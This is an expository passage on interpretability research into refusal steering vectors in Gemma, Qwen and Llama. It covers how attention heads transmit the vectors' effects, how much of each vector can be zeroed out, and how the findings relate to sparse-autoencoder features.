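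Cheng and colleagues also tested how the vectors affect attention heads. A head computes attention scores, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and values, which determine what information it takes from them. They ran each model without steering, saved the attention scores, and put them back into the steered run, so the vector could not change which tokens the heads drew on. This reduced the steering effect by only 8.83 percentage points on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64 points.

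The vector therefore works mostly by changing the information that heads pass on. Much of this change differs between inputs only in size, because each head always multiplies the vector by the same matrices. This means one fixed vector can have a fairly consistent effect, whether it is a difference in means or an SAE's decoder vector.

The heads can also reveal effects that are hard to see in the vector itself. The tokens that one of Gemma's trained vectors would promote directly looked meaningless, but after the vector had passed through particular heads, the top tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". The output score that Arad and colleagues use to choose SAE features starts from the directly promoted tokens, so it could miss features that work through later heads.

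### Do the vectors need to be dense?

One result from Cheng and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that a vector steers well because it moves many features together. They set most of the numbers in each vector to zero, keeping only those to which the model's refusal was most sensitive. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85 percent of the numbers zeroed in Gemma, 88 percent in Qwen and 96 percent in Llama. (The abstract gives a range of 90 to 99 percent.) In an extreme case, the difference in means for Llama had only 9 of its 3,072 numbers left, and its success on one set of harmful requests fell by about 5 percent.

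But these are numbers in the residual stream, not SAE features, so a vector with few nonzero numbers can still change the activations of many features. Suppose a model has one feature along (1,1) and another along (1,−1). The vector (1,0) has only one nonzero number, but it is an equal mixture of both features. Similarly, a vector with nine nonzero numbers could have sizeable dot products with hundreds of decoder vectors.

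The result shows that steering doesn't need all the detail in a contrast vector. The three kinds of vector also kept the same entries more often than chance would predict, which suggests that they share a small useful part and differ mostly in the rest. Some of what a difference in means picks up from its examples is probably noise that doesn't prevent steering.

Cheng and colleagues also removed numbers from the vectors at random, and the vectors kept most of their effect until about 40 percent of the numbers were gone. They take this as a sign that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many numbers. A simpler possibility is that the original coefficient was larger than necessary. Removing 40 percent of the numbers at random also removes, on average, 40 percent of the vector's dot product with any direction that the model uses, which is like reducing the coefficient from 1 to 0.6.

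A better test of the explanation would remove SAE features, rather than individual coordinates, from a contrast vector. If the vector's effect weakened gradually as more features were removed, that would be good evidence that the behaviour depends on many of them. If removing one or two features were enough to eliminate the effect, the advantage of a difference in means would more likely come from using labelled examples to find the right direction.
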